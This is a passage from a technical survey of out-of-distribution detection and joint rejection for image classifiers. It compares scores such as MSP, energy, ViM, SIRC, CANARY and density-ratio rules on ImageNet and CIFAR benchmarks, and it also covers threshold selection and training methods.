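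The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, as do those in the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, so both sets were collected in the same way. The difficulty was finding classes that don't overlap with the 1,000. Researchers had previously used "pastry dough" as an OOD class, although ImageNet has a class "dough". ImageNet's labels belong to a hierarchy of concepts, and Yang and colleagues removed every class above or below one of the 1,000. They also removed all living things because the hierarchy classifies them inconsistently. For example, it does not list "herbivore" above "cattle".

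Some remaining cases were also ambiguous, because a network trained to distinguish dogs from vehicles may have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or an unfamiliar example of a known one. Yang and colleagues replaced each training class with the broadest category that still kept it separate from the others, and excluded anything in those categories. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more checking images, to avoid pairs that people confuse, such as violins and violas. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. The cleaning makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the new classes closest to the training classes, including every unfamiliar animal.

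They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs in percent for some of the scores. OpenImage-O is an earlier set of new classes from another source, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of known classes. ASH-B reshapes the features before scoring.

| Score | Outlier label: ImageNet and OpenImage-O | Outlier label: ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD | Failure label: ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD | Failure label: ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD |
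|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | **86.9** | **76.1** |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | **80.5** | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 67.1 |
| ASH-B | **90.1** | 79.5 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 58.4 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, no score beat MSP by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the scores disagreed most and found that ViM tends to reject images that look like textures, while ASH-B tends to reject images containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both, so part of the gains on it probably came from how the images looked.

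Under the failure label, the maximum logit's small remaining lead disappears and MSP is 2.8 points ahead. The maximum logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating new classes from correctly classified images (86.3% against 86.9%). It was better only at ranking misclassified images above new classes (61.8% against 54.7%), which improves the score under the outlier label but not under the failure label. Xia and Bouganis had found the same explanation for energy's advantage on iNaturalist, and here it accounts for the maximum logit's whole gain.

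### Sensitivity to how an image looks

Yang and colleagues give an example similar to the blurred cat. A ResNet-50 correctly classified a picture of an ostrich with an MSP close to 100%, and still did so with an MSP of 98% after they zoomed in. Before the zoom, the picture ranked above more than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD on each of the four scores they examined. Afterwards, it ranked above 95% of them on MSP, 84% on energy, and about 61% on ViM and ReAct. A threshold that rejects three-quarters of the new-class images would therefore reject the zoomed-in ostrich with ViM or ReAct but keep it with MSP or energy.

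They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then counted the correctly classified images that the threshold would also reject.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet images | Corrupted images | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | **54%** | **42%** |
| Maximum logit | **18%** | 66% | 59% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ReAct | 27% | 74% | 68% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
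| Mahalanobis | 59% | 92% | 80% |

On ordinary images, MSP, the maximum logit and energy reject about the same number of correct predictions. When the images' appearance changes, every score rejects far more, and MSP rejects the fewest. Even so, losing half of the correct predictions on corrupted images would be a serious drawback in most applications.

One possible explanation is that renditions differ more from ImageNet photographs than the new-class images do. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from the closest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network trained on other images without labels. They sorted both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by distance and fitted a line to each dataset's AUROCs. For energy, the lines started at about 86% for renditions and 77% for new classes, so at a given distance it detected renditions more easily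 than new-class images. ViM and ReAct showed a similar gap, but for MSP the difference was not statistically significant.

Another check used networks with random parameters. Such a network has no training distribution, so a detector should perform at chance. On ImageNet-OOD, detectors stayed close to chance, but they tended to mark blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID. Part of a detector's score for a blurred image may therefore come from the network's structure rather than its training data.

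These results don't show that MSP detects new classes well. When the ID images were renditions, every score had an AUROC below 50% for telling them from ImageNet-OOD, and MSP's was 48%. That test uses the outlier label, so a score does worse if it rejects renditions that the network misclassified. With the failure label, MSP's AUROC on the same images was 76%. All 13 networks were convolutional, so transformers might behave differently.

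### Confident errors under covariate shift

Shin and Kim evaluated scores against the failure label alone and examined what the features could add to MSP. They tested five ImageNet classifiers on images under covariate shift: 75 combinations of corruption type and strength, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers find hard. The table shows the average excess AURC over these 77 test sets for three of the classifiers, multiplied by 1,000.

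| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Energy | 97.6 | 112.4 | 182.4 |
| ViM | 128.8 | 94.0 | 123.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 270.5 | 247.1 | 193.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 320.1 | 77.6 | 109.7 |
| CANARY | **57.8** | **56.9** | **78.0** |

OOD detection scores again did worse than MSP. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 42%, so it ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than not. On ConvNeXt-B it did better than the energy score, which shows how much the performance of these scores depends on the network.

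CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method. In ViT-B/16, small changes to an image's features in 767 of the 768 directions barely change MSP, so an error could be detectable in the features without lowering MSP.

Many feature-based scores were tested, first alone and then combined with MSP, to find out which traces are useful. Comparing an image with training examples of its predicted class, instead of with all training examples, improved AUROC by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP. The comparison mostly measured how clearly the image belonged to one class, which MSP already measures.

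CANARY therefore discards the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the directions that remain, it measures the distance from the image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the MSP to percentiles on correctly classified validation images and combines them:

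$$S(x) = w\ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

Here $s_m$ is the percentile of the MSP, and $s_r$ is the share of those validation images that lie further from their neighbours than $x$ does. A high value of either means the image looks typical. Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ using ordinary ImageNet images and no shifted ones. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so the MSP always had most of the weight.

The choice of reference images mattered most on ImageNet-A. Distance to training images of the predicted class still improved on MSP with every network, but distance to training images of any class made ViT-B/16's results worse. The two distances correspond roughly to the two labels, since an image unlike anything in the training set may be an outlier, and one unlike other members of its predicted class may be misclassified.

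Across the five networks, CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests, and the three exceptions were within the variation between random seeds. But 375 of these tests used corruptions, so the count is limited evidence about natural shifts. The gains were also small where MSP was already good, with average AUROC rising from 85.4% to 85.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4. To check that MSP's quality was responsible, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. CANARY raised AUROC by 0.42 points for the version with the weaker MSP and by 0.08 points for the other. On CIFAR-100, a different feature-based score, fDBD, had higher average AUROCs than CANARY, although it fell well below MSP on some ImageNet tests.

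All of these images belong to classes the networks were trained on, so the study doesn't show whether CANARY detects new classes. Shin and Kim also point out that CANARY can't catch an error when a shifted image has features typical of the wrong class in every direction. The image's MSP is then high and its neighbours are close, so the system accepts the wrong answer.

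## Rejecting both kinds of input at once

CANARY targets errors on known classes, while joint rejection must also reject inputs from new classes. The density ratio is the best score for OOD detection alone, but *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the best score changes when detection is combined with classification.

### A cost for each kind of mistake

Xia and Bouganis assign a loss to each input that the system accepts. The loss is 0 for a correctly classified ID input, $\beta$ for a misclassified one and $1-\beta$ for an OOD input, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ as the share of ID inputs, the average loss per accepted input is

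$$R = \frac{\alpha\beta\,P_{\text{tr}}(\text{accepted, wrong}) + (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)\,P_{\text{OOD}}(\text{accepted})}{\alpha\,P_{\text{tr}}(\text{accepted}) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{OOD}}(\text{accepted})}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.5, this is half the ordinary selective risk, so it ranks scores the same way. When $\beta$ is 0.8, accepting a mislabelled cat carries four times the penalty of accepting a car.

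In the numerator, $\alpha\beta$ weights the misclassified inputs and $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ weights the OOD inputs. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore shifts the balance between these weights as much as the same increase in $\beta$ would. Because $\alpha$ is usually unknown, even an operator who is certain how serious each kind of mistake is may not know which kind matters more in total.

### SIRC: trust the softmax until the features look unusual

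Xia and Bouganis designed a score for this problem called SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. It combines a main score $S_1$, which should detect misclassified inputs, with a second score $S_2$, which should help detect OOD inputs:

$$S_{\text{SIRC}} = -\left(S_1^{\max} - S_1\right)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

$S_1$ is either MSP or negative softmax entropy, and $S_1^{\max}$ is its maximum possible value. With MSP, the first bracket is $1 - \text{MSP}$, which measures the network's uncertainty about its answer. The second bracket scales this up when $S_2$ is low. For $S_2$, Xia and Bouganis used either the negative ViM residual or the L1 norm of the features (the sum of their absolute values). They expected neither to help separate right answers from wrong ones on ID inputs, which a designer can check on held-out ID data.

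The constants $a$ and $b$ also come from ID data alone. If $S_2$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ID inputs, then

$$a = \mu - 3\sigma \qquad b = \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the system uses MSP and accepts inputs with a SIRC score of at least −0.2. The MSP it requires then depends on how typical the features are:

| $S_2$ | Factor multiplying the doubt | Lowest MSP accepted |
|---|---|---|
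| 2σ above the ID mean | 1.01 | 80.1% |
| At the ID mean | 1.05 | 80.9% |
| 3σ below | 2 | 90.0% |
| 5σ below | 8.4 | 97.6% |
| 7σ below | 55.6 | 99.6% |

SIRC's boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is an S-shaped curve in the plane of $S_1$ and $S_2$. For typical inputs, the curve is almost parallel to the $S_2$ axis, so acceptance depends almost entirely on MSP. ViM adds its two scores, which gives a straight boundary, so making it more sensitive to unusual features also changes many decisions on ordinary inputs. GradNorm, another OOD score, in effect multiplies a softmax score by the L1 norm. Adding a constant to one of the scores in a plain product can completely change how inputs are ranked, whereas SIRC sets its constants from the mean and spread of $S_2$.

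The next table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200. Each threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified ID images, and the figures show what percentage of other images it accepts. The last column averages over nine OOD datasets.

| Score | Misclassified images | Near classes | Textures | Colonoscopy frames | Noise | Average OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | **52.1** | 59.7 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 56.8 | 43.3 |
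| Entropy | 54.1 | **58.5** | 30.8 | 17.6 | 51.6 | 38.2 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 68.7 | 22.5 | **14.2** | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 80.3 | **7.6** | 44.6 | **0.3** | 38.1 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | **52.1** | 60.0 | 19.8 | 27.3 | 11.0 | 35.0 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0 | 58.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | **30.1** |

SIRC kept almost all of the softmax scores' ability to detect errors. It also worked when the second score was poor. On the colonoscopy frames, where the residual badly degraded ViM's result, the share of images SIRC accepted was less than one percentage point higher than with its softmax score alone.

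The average gain overstates how much SIRC would help with photographs. SIRC with entropy and the residual accepted, on average, 8.2 percentage points fewer OOD images than entropy alone, but nearly two-thirds of this gain came from random noise. Without the noise images, the average gain would be 3.4 points. SIRC gave no improvement on near classes.

Xia and Bouganis then varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ one at a time, holding the other at 0.5. MSP did best when either was close to 1, where misclassified ID images dominate the risk. SIRC with entropy and the residual beat MSP at most other settings. Energy and ViM beat MSP only when OOD images were common and came from distant sources such as textures, medical images and noise. They were always worse than MSP on photographs of new objects, plants and animals.

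SIRC had mixed results in later tests. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues compared scores on mixtures of ID and OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the SIRC variant based on entropy and the L1 norm lowered AURC (multiplied by 1,000) from 203 to 198 with near OOD images and from 368 to 350 with far ones. On ImageNet with the transformer DeiT-B, every SIRC variant was worse than MSP. The closest had an AURC of 245 against MSP's 241 with near OOD images, and 102 against 98 with far ones.

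### The best rule adds the two risks

SIRC, proposed by Xia and Bouganis, is a heuristic. Narasimhan and colleagues derived the optimal rule, assuming all the probabilities are known. They assign a penalty of $c_{\text{in}}$ to rejecting an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ to accepting an OOD input and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ to accepting a misclassified ID input. These penalties also account for the share of OOD inputs, so an operator who expects more OOD inputs would raise $c_{\text{out}}$.

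Let $g(x)$ be the OOD-to-ID density ratio, the earlier density ratio turned upside down:

$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}$$

Accepting inputs near $x$ costs $(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-m(x))\,p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ for the likely errors and $c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$ for the OOD inputs. Rejecting them costs $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{tr}}(x)$. Dividing everything by $p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ shows that rejection is cheaper when

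$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-m(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the expected error and the density ratio. Setting $c_{\text{out}}=0$ gives Chow's rule, and setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ gives the rule for OOD detection.

The earlier one-dimensional example had two classes centred at −2 and +2, with OOD inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10. With both costs set to 0.1, the rule rejects an input when $0.8(1-m(x)) + 0.1g(x)$ is above 0.1.

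| $x$ | Error term | Density term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.093 | 0.493 | **reject** |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.128 | **reject** |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.025 | 0.025 | accept |
| 8 | about $10^{-14}$ | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | **reject** |

The rule rejects an input at 0 because the classes are equally likely there, and one at 8 because it is almost certainly OOD. It also rejects an input at 0.6, where neither term is above 0.1 but their sum is. The rule rejects all inputs less than 0.70 or more than 3.66 from zero. This removes 85% of the classifier's errors and 70% of OOD inputs, but also 14% of ID inputs.

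SIRC multiplies its two terms, whereas this rule adds them. At $x=8$, the doubt about the label, $1 - \text{MSP}$, is about $10^{-14}$, so the product stays small unless the other factor is enormous. For SIRC to rank that input below a typical ID input with an MSP of 99%, $S_2$ would have to be about 30 standard deviations below its ID mean. If the MSP has rounded to exactly 1, the product is zero and the input gets the highest possible SIRC score, however unusual its features are.

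Narasimhan and colleagues turned the sum into a usable score by substituting MSP for $m(x)$ and an existing OOD score for the density ratio. However, most OOD scores are built to rank inputs, and the sum also depends on how large the scores are. If an OOD score ranks inputs perfectly but is a thousand times too large, the MSP will have little effect on the sum.

Their tests on ImageNet show this weakness. They plotted joint risk against the share of inputs rejected and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. The risk counted an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as a misclassified ID one.

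| Score | Faces (CelebA) | Indoor and outdoor scenes (Places365) | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.178 | 0.211 | **0.219** | 0.327 |
| Weighted sum with residual | **0.145** | **0.191** | 0.252 | 0.378 |
| Weighted sum with L1 norm | 0.337 | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.333 |

The sum with the residual beat SIRC on five of the eight OOD datasets tested, but was worse than plain MSP on the other three. The sum with the L1 norm was worse than MSP on all eight. A rule of the right form can still fail when the score used in place of the density ratio estimates it poorly, so SIRC can be the safer choice because it limits the influence of its second score.

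### What Franc and colleagues prove

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs that the system may reject, while others define the problem differently. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) alone proposes three definitions of the best classifier with a reject option for mixed inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to accept at least a share $T$ of ID inputs. Subject to that, they minimise

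$$(1-\gamma)\,R_{\text{ID}} + \gamma\,\text{FPR}$$

where $R_{\text{ID}}$ is the error rate among accepted ID inputs, FPR is the share of OOD inputs accepted, and $\gamma$ sets the relative cost. None of these quantities depends on how common OOD inputs are, so the best rule stays the same when their share changes.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best classifier for this problem is the one that would be best on ID inputs alone. A designer therefore doesn't have to sacrifice ID accuracy to obtain the best overall system, at least when the true probabilities are known. They also prove that, for any given classifier, an optimal rejector ranks inputs by

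$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\gamma T}{1-\gamma}\,g(x)$$

and accepts those with the lowest values. Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if the input is ID, which is $1-m(x)$ for the best classifier.

The formula follows from minimizing the loss while accepting the required share of ID inputs. Accepting inputs near $x$ adds $(1-\gamma)\,r(x)\,p_{\text{tr}}(x)/T$ to the loss through errors and $\gamma\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$ through OOD inputs. It also adds $p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ to the share of ID inputs accepted. Dividing the added loss by $p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ and rescaling gives $s(x)$.

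On a plot of $r$ against $g$, the optimal boundary is a straight line. SIRC's boundary is curved even when its two scores are the true $r$ and $g$, so SIRC is not optimal in general. Neither is a threshold on MSP or on the density ratio alone, which gives a line parallel to one of the axes. There are exceptions, such as the one-dimensional example with OOD inputs normally distributed around zero, where MSP alone would be enough.

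Franc and colleagues also prove that joint rejection is not PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable from ID data alone, except in the trivial case where there is only one rejector to choose from. A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will with high probability come close to the best solution whatever the underlying distributions.

The example on a line shows why. If OOD inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the right rule rejects an input at 8, and if they cluster around zero, it accepts one at 4.5. The ID data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm given only those data can't determine which rule to learn. The theorem covers the worst case, so a score can still work well on the OOD inputs a system happens to receive, but any guarantee requires an assumption about those inputs.

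### Estimating the density ratio from unlabelled inputs

A deployed system can record the inputs it receives without knowing which are OOD. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both use such a mixture, together with the ID training data, to estimate the density ratio. They train a second classifier to tell the recorded inputs from the training inputs. If there are equally many of each, its odds that $x$ came from the recorded group should approach

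$$q(x) = \pi\,g(x) + (1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the OOD share of the recorded inputs. Rearranging gives

$$g(x) = \frac{q(x) - (1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

Suppose half of the recorded inputs are OOD. A clear photograph of a Siamese has almost no chance of being OOD, so its odds should be near 0.5. A photograph with odds of 5.5 has a density ratio of 10.

The method still requires $\pi$, which is unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it from inputs that are certain to be ID. Since $g(x)$ is zero for these inputs, their average odds equal $1-\pi$. In practice, the researchers used a random subset of ID images.

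Franc and colleagues learn the same quantity while training the second classifier. An ordinary logistic classifier can produce odds as low as zero, although the true odds never fall below the ID share of the mixture. Their method, POSCOD, adds a constant to keep the odds above that floor:

$$q(x) = |a| + e^{\theta^{\top}\phi(x)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features from the original classifier with a 1 appended, and training fits both $\theta$ and $a$. The formula is exact if the ID and OOD features have normal distributions with the same spread. POSCOD also requires that the OOD distribution not be a mixture containing the ID distribution, because otherwise the data would not determine $\pi$.

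Franc and colleagues tested these ideas on an ImageNet classifier. They first trained the second classifier on labelled OOD images, to compare SIRC with the weighted sum when both have a good density ratio. The table shows the area under the curve of joint risk against the share of ID images accepted, in percent, with $\gamma=0.5$. SSB-hard and NINCO contain images from new classes that are similar to the ImageNet classes.

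| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC, usual constants | 13.24 | 10.94 | 6.39 | 10.49 | 8.59 |
| Weighted sum, weight from the formula | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.37 |
| SIRC, constants tuned on test data | 6.59 | **6.61** | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |
| Weighted sum, tuned on test data | **5.88** | 6.67 | **4.04** | **4.23** | **5.82** |

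With constants that a real system could use, the weighted sum clearly outperformed SIRC. When Franc and colleagues tuned both methods on the test data, most of the gap disappeared except on textures, and SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO. Much of SIRC's disadvantage therefore comes from how it sets its constants, and the shape of its boundary matters less. Its way of setting them suits a weak second score better than an accurate density ratio.

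The quality of the density ratio matters far more than the choice between SIRC and the weighted sum. On SSB-hard, POSCOD reached 6.37% using only an unlabelled mixture. The best result from combining MSP with an existing OOD score was 16.99%, obtained with SIRC and hardly better than MSP alone. SIRC also beat the weighted sum on NINCO when both used existing scores.

POSCOD had a large advantage, however, because the OOD images in its training mixture came from the same dataset as those in the test. No image was used in both, but the new classes and the style of photograph were the same. This setup is realistic for a system that keeps receiving the same kinds of OOD input, but too favourable for one that receives new kinds.

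Narasimhan and colleagues tested their mixture-trained method on CIFAR-100 with OOD training images that either differed from the OOD test images or matched them. When the OOD training images were a random collection from the internet, the method reduced the joint risk area on house numbers from MSP's 0.318 to 0.289. When they were also house numbers, it reduced the area from 0.313 to 0.221, even though only 10% of the mixture was OOD instead of 90%. In the mismatched test, the sum of MSP and the residual reached 0.204 without any OOD training images. On textures, the mixture-trained method did better, with an area of 0.249 compared with 0.461 for the sum.

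### Two scores, each with its own threshold

Another way to combine two scores is to give each its own threshold. Li and colleagues accept an input only if its OOD score is at least $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$ and its confidence score is at least $\tau_{\text{ID}}$. They use MSP as the confidence score in all their tests. The two scores don't need to be on comparable scales, since the system never adds or multiplies them.

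Separate thresholds on MSP and the density ratio give an L-shaped boundary, whereas Franc and colleagues prove that the optimal boundary is a sloping line. In the one-dimensional example, the two thresholds can still produce the same decisions as the optimal rule, with the MSP threshold rejecting everything within 0.70 of zero and the density-ratio threshold rejecting everything beyond 3.66. This is not always possible with more varied inputs. The optimal rule can reject an input that is moderately doubtful on both scores while accepting one that is equally doubtful on only one. If the two thresholds accept both inputs, tightening one to reject the first may also reject the second.

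To measure such a system, Li and colleagues extend the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Let $A$ be the number of inputs accepted, $N_{\text{ID}}$ the number of ID inputs and $C$ the number of accepted ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is $C/A$, recall is $C/N_{\text{ID}}$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{A + N_{\text{ID}}}$$

DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the highest $F_1$ that any pair of thresholds achieves.

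In the earlier example with ten inputs, score A ranked them C C C O C C O M O M and score B ranked them C M C C M C O C O O. The best $F_1$ is $10/13$, or 0.77, for A alone, accepting its first six inputs, and $10/15$, or 0.67, for B alone, accepting its first eight. If the O that A ranks fourth is the one that B ranks last, accepting only inputs in both A's top six and B's top eight leaves exactly the five correctly classified inputs, and $F_1$ rises to $10/12$, or 0.83. No score can do better with this classifier, because its two misclassified inputs count towards $N_{\text{ID}}$ even if they are rejected.

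DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, which Li and colleagues measure on ID inputs only. DS-AURC is the average, over all levels of coverage, of the lowest selective risk that any pair gives at each level.

Li and colleagues report that double scoring consistently outperforms single scoring. The table shows the F1 (in percent) for MSP alone and the best DS-F1 from pairing MSP with another score they tested.

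| Classifier and OOD images | MSP alone | Best pair | Score paired with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.42 | 67.67 | nearest neighbours |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.03 | 59.16 | GRAM |
| ImageNet, near | 70.55 | 70.70 | OpenMax |
| ImageNet, far | 79.05 | 79.60 | OpenMax |

OpenMax, an older open-set method, estimates a probability for an unknown class. The gains on near OOD images are tiny. A classifier with 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 would reach an F1 of 87.2% with a perfect rejector, and the best pair closed about one-eightieth of the gap to that score.

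The definitions of DS-F1 and DS-AURC also guarantee part of the improvement. Li and colleagues choose the best thresholds on the test data, and they can set $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$ so low that it rejects nothing. The pair then behaves like MSP alone, so adding a second score can't lower DS-F1, even if that score is a random number. A second score can't worsen DS-AURC either, because DS-AURC uses the lowest risk at each coverage. For this reason alone, pairing MSP with itself reduced AURC from 202.59 to 202.38 (multiplied by 1,000) on CIFAR-100 with near OOD images.

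Some of the improvements in DS-AURC are much too large for this to explain. On ImageNet with far OOD images, DS-AURC fell from 98 with MSP to 77 when Mahalanobis distance was the second score. Mahalanobis distance alone had an AURC of 99, so the two scores must have detected different failures. A system could get this benefit only if suitable thresholds can be found without the test data.

In one such test, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, and then applied those thresholds to a test set whose OOD inputs were handwritten digits.

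| Score | F1 with thresholds from CIFAR-10 | Best F1 on the digits test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | **26.0** | **31.9** |

The pair kept a small advantage, which is better evidence for double scoring than the guaranteed gains. But it lost 5.9 points with thresholds from CIFAR-10, far more than the 1.1 points it gained over ReAct, so ReAct with one well-chosen threshold would have beaten it. The best threshold for MSP in the pair fell from 0.927 on the validation data to 0.371 on the test data, so the system was rejecting many ID images unnecessarily. The test covered only one network and one change of OOD data, and Li and colleagues call threshold selection underexplored.

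### Choosing a threshold when the OOD inputs are unknown

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for every OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. Without OOD examples, the designer can't measure how many OOD inputs a threshold would accept. But *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that the designer can use ID data alone to set the share of ID inputs that the system will wrongly reject.

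*DSDE* (2024) gives the usual formula. Let $\hat F(s)$ be the share of ID examples with a score of $s$ or less. To reject 5% of ID inputs, the threshold is

$$t = \min\{s : \hat F(s) \ge 0.05\}$$

With 1,000 examples, $t$ is the 50th lowest score, and the system rejects any input that scores $t$ or lower. This procedure is a statistical test of whether an input came from the ID distribution. Its p-value is $\hat F$ evaluated at the input's score. The examples should not come from the network's training data, because networks tend to be more confident on that data. With 1,000 examples, the threshold's false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

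For joint rejection, Xia and Bouganis set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ID examples instead of 95% of all ID examples. This requires labels, which can also be used to measure how many misclassified ID inputs the threshold accepts. If two thresholds are used and each alone rejects 5% of correctly classified inputs, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

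A threshold set on ID data keeps its false-alarm rate only while the distribution of ID inputs stays the same. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that one threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates for different classes. Suppose a threshold rejects 2% of Siamese cats and 10% of Persians. It rejects 6% of the cats if the two breeds are equally common, but 9.2% if nine in ten are Persians. Setting a separate threshold for each class, as the paper's title suggests, makes the overall rate less sensitive to the mix of classes.

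An operator can instead fix the share of all inputs to reject, which requires only the scores of recent inputs, not labels. However, the system may then accept too many OOD inputs when they become more common. If 30% of inputs are OOD and the system can reject only 10% of inputs, at least 20 of every 90 inputs it accepts will be OOD, even if its score separates OOD inputs perfectly.

If accepting an OOD input is the more serious mistake, a fixed false-alarm rate gives little protection. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, note that thresholds accepting 95% of ID inputs have also accepted 60% to 96% of OOD inputs in a standard benchmark. The designer can choose a stricter threshold by using stand-ins for OOD inputs, such as the misclassified ID inputs that DeVries and Taylor used. Li and colleagues suggest generating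 artificial images as stand-ins but have not tested this.

Vishwakarma and colleagues instead adjust the threshold after deployment, using expert labels for some of the inputs the system receives. In tests on artificial data and standard OOD datasets, this kept the share of OOD inputs accepted at or below 5% while accepting as many ID inputs as it could. The method works with any score, but if the score separates ID from OOD inputs poorly, the system will have to reject many more ID inputs to stay within the limit.

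## Training a network for both tasks

The rejection rules so far apply to a network that is already trained. Adding a term to the loss or images to the training data can change how the scores of correct predictions, wrong predictions and OOD inputs are distributed. The tests below use MSP as the score unless stated otherwise.

### Two methods made for OOD detection

With outlier exposure, which adds outliers to the training data, the network minimises

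$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log \pi_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\tilde{x})\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second measures how far the softmax output for an outlier $\tilde{x}$ is from $U$, an even split over the classes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This second term pushes outliers towards the lowest possible MSP, $1/K$, but contains nothing to separate a correctly classified Siamese from a misclassified one.

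Logit normalisation needs no extra images. During training, it replaces the logits $v$ in the softmax formula with

$$\frac{v}{\tau\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the logit vector and $\tau$ is a constant. In ordinary training, a network can reduce its loss on an image it already classifies correctly just by making the logits larger. Doubling the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example raises the probability of the top breed from 84% to 98%. With logit normalisation, the doubled logits give the same loss as the originals, so the network gains nothing by stretching them.

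Zhu and colleagues trained networks with both methods and measured AUROC for failure prediction, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Outlier exposure | Logit normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | **90.1** | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | **93.1** | **93.1** | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | **93.1** | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | **84.9** | 83.8 | 79.6 |
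| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | **88.5** | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | **86.2** | 84.3 | 78.1 |

Outlier exposure did little harm to AUROC on CIFAR-10 with two of the networks, but FPR95 rose in all six rows. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, whose AUROC didn't change, a threshold that keeps 95% of right answers would accept 39% of the wrong ones instead of 30%. Both methods also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, by up to 0.6 points with outlier exposure and 1.7 with logit normalisation.

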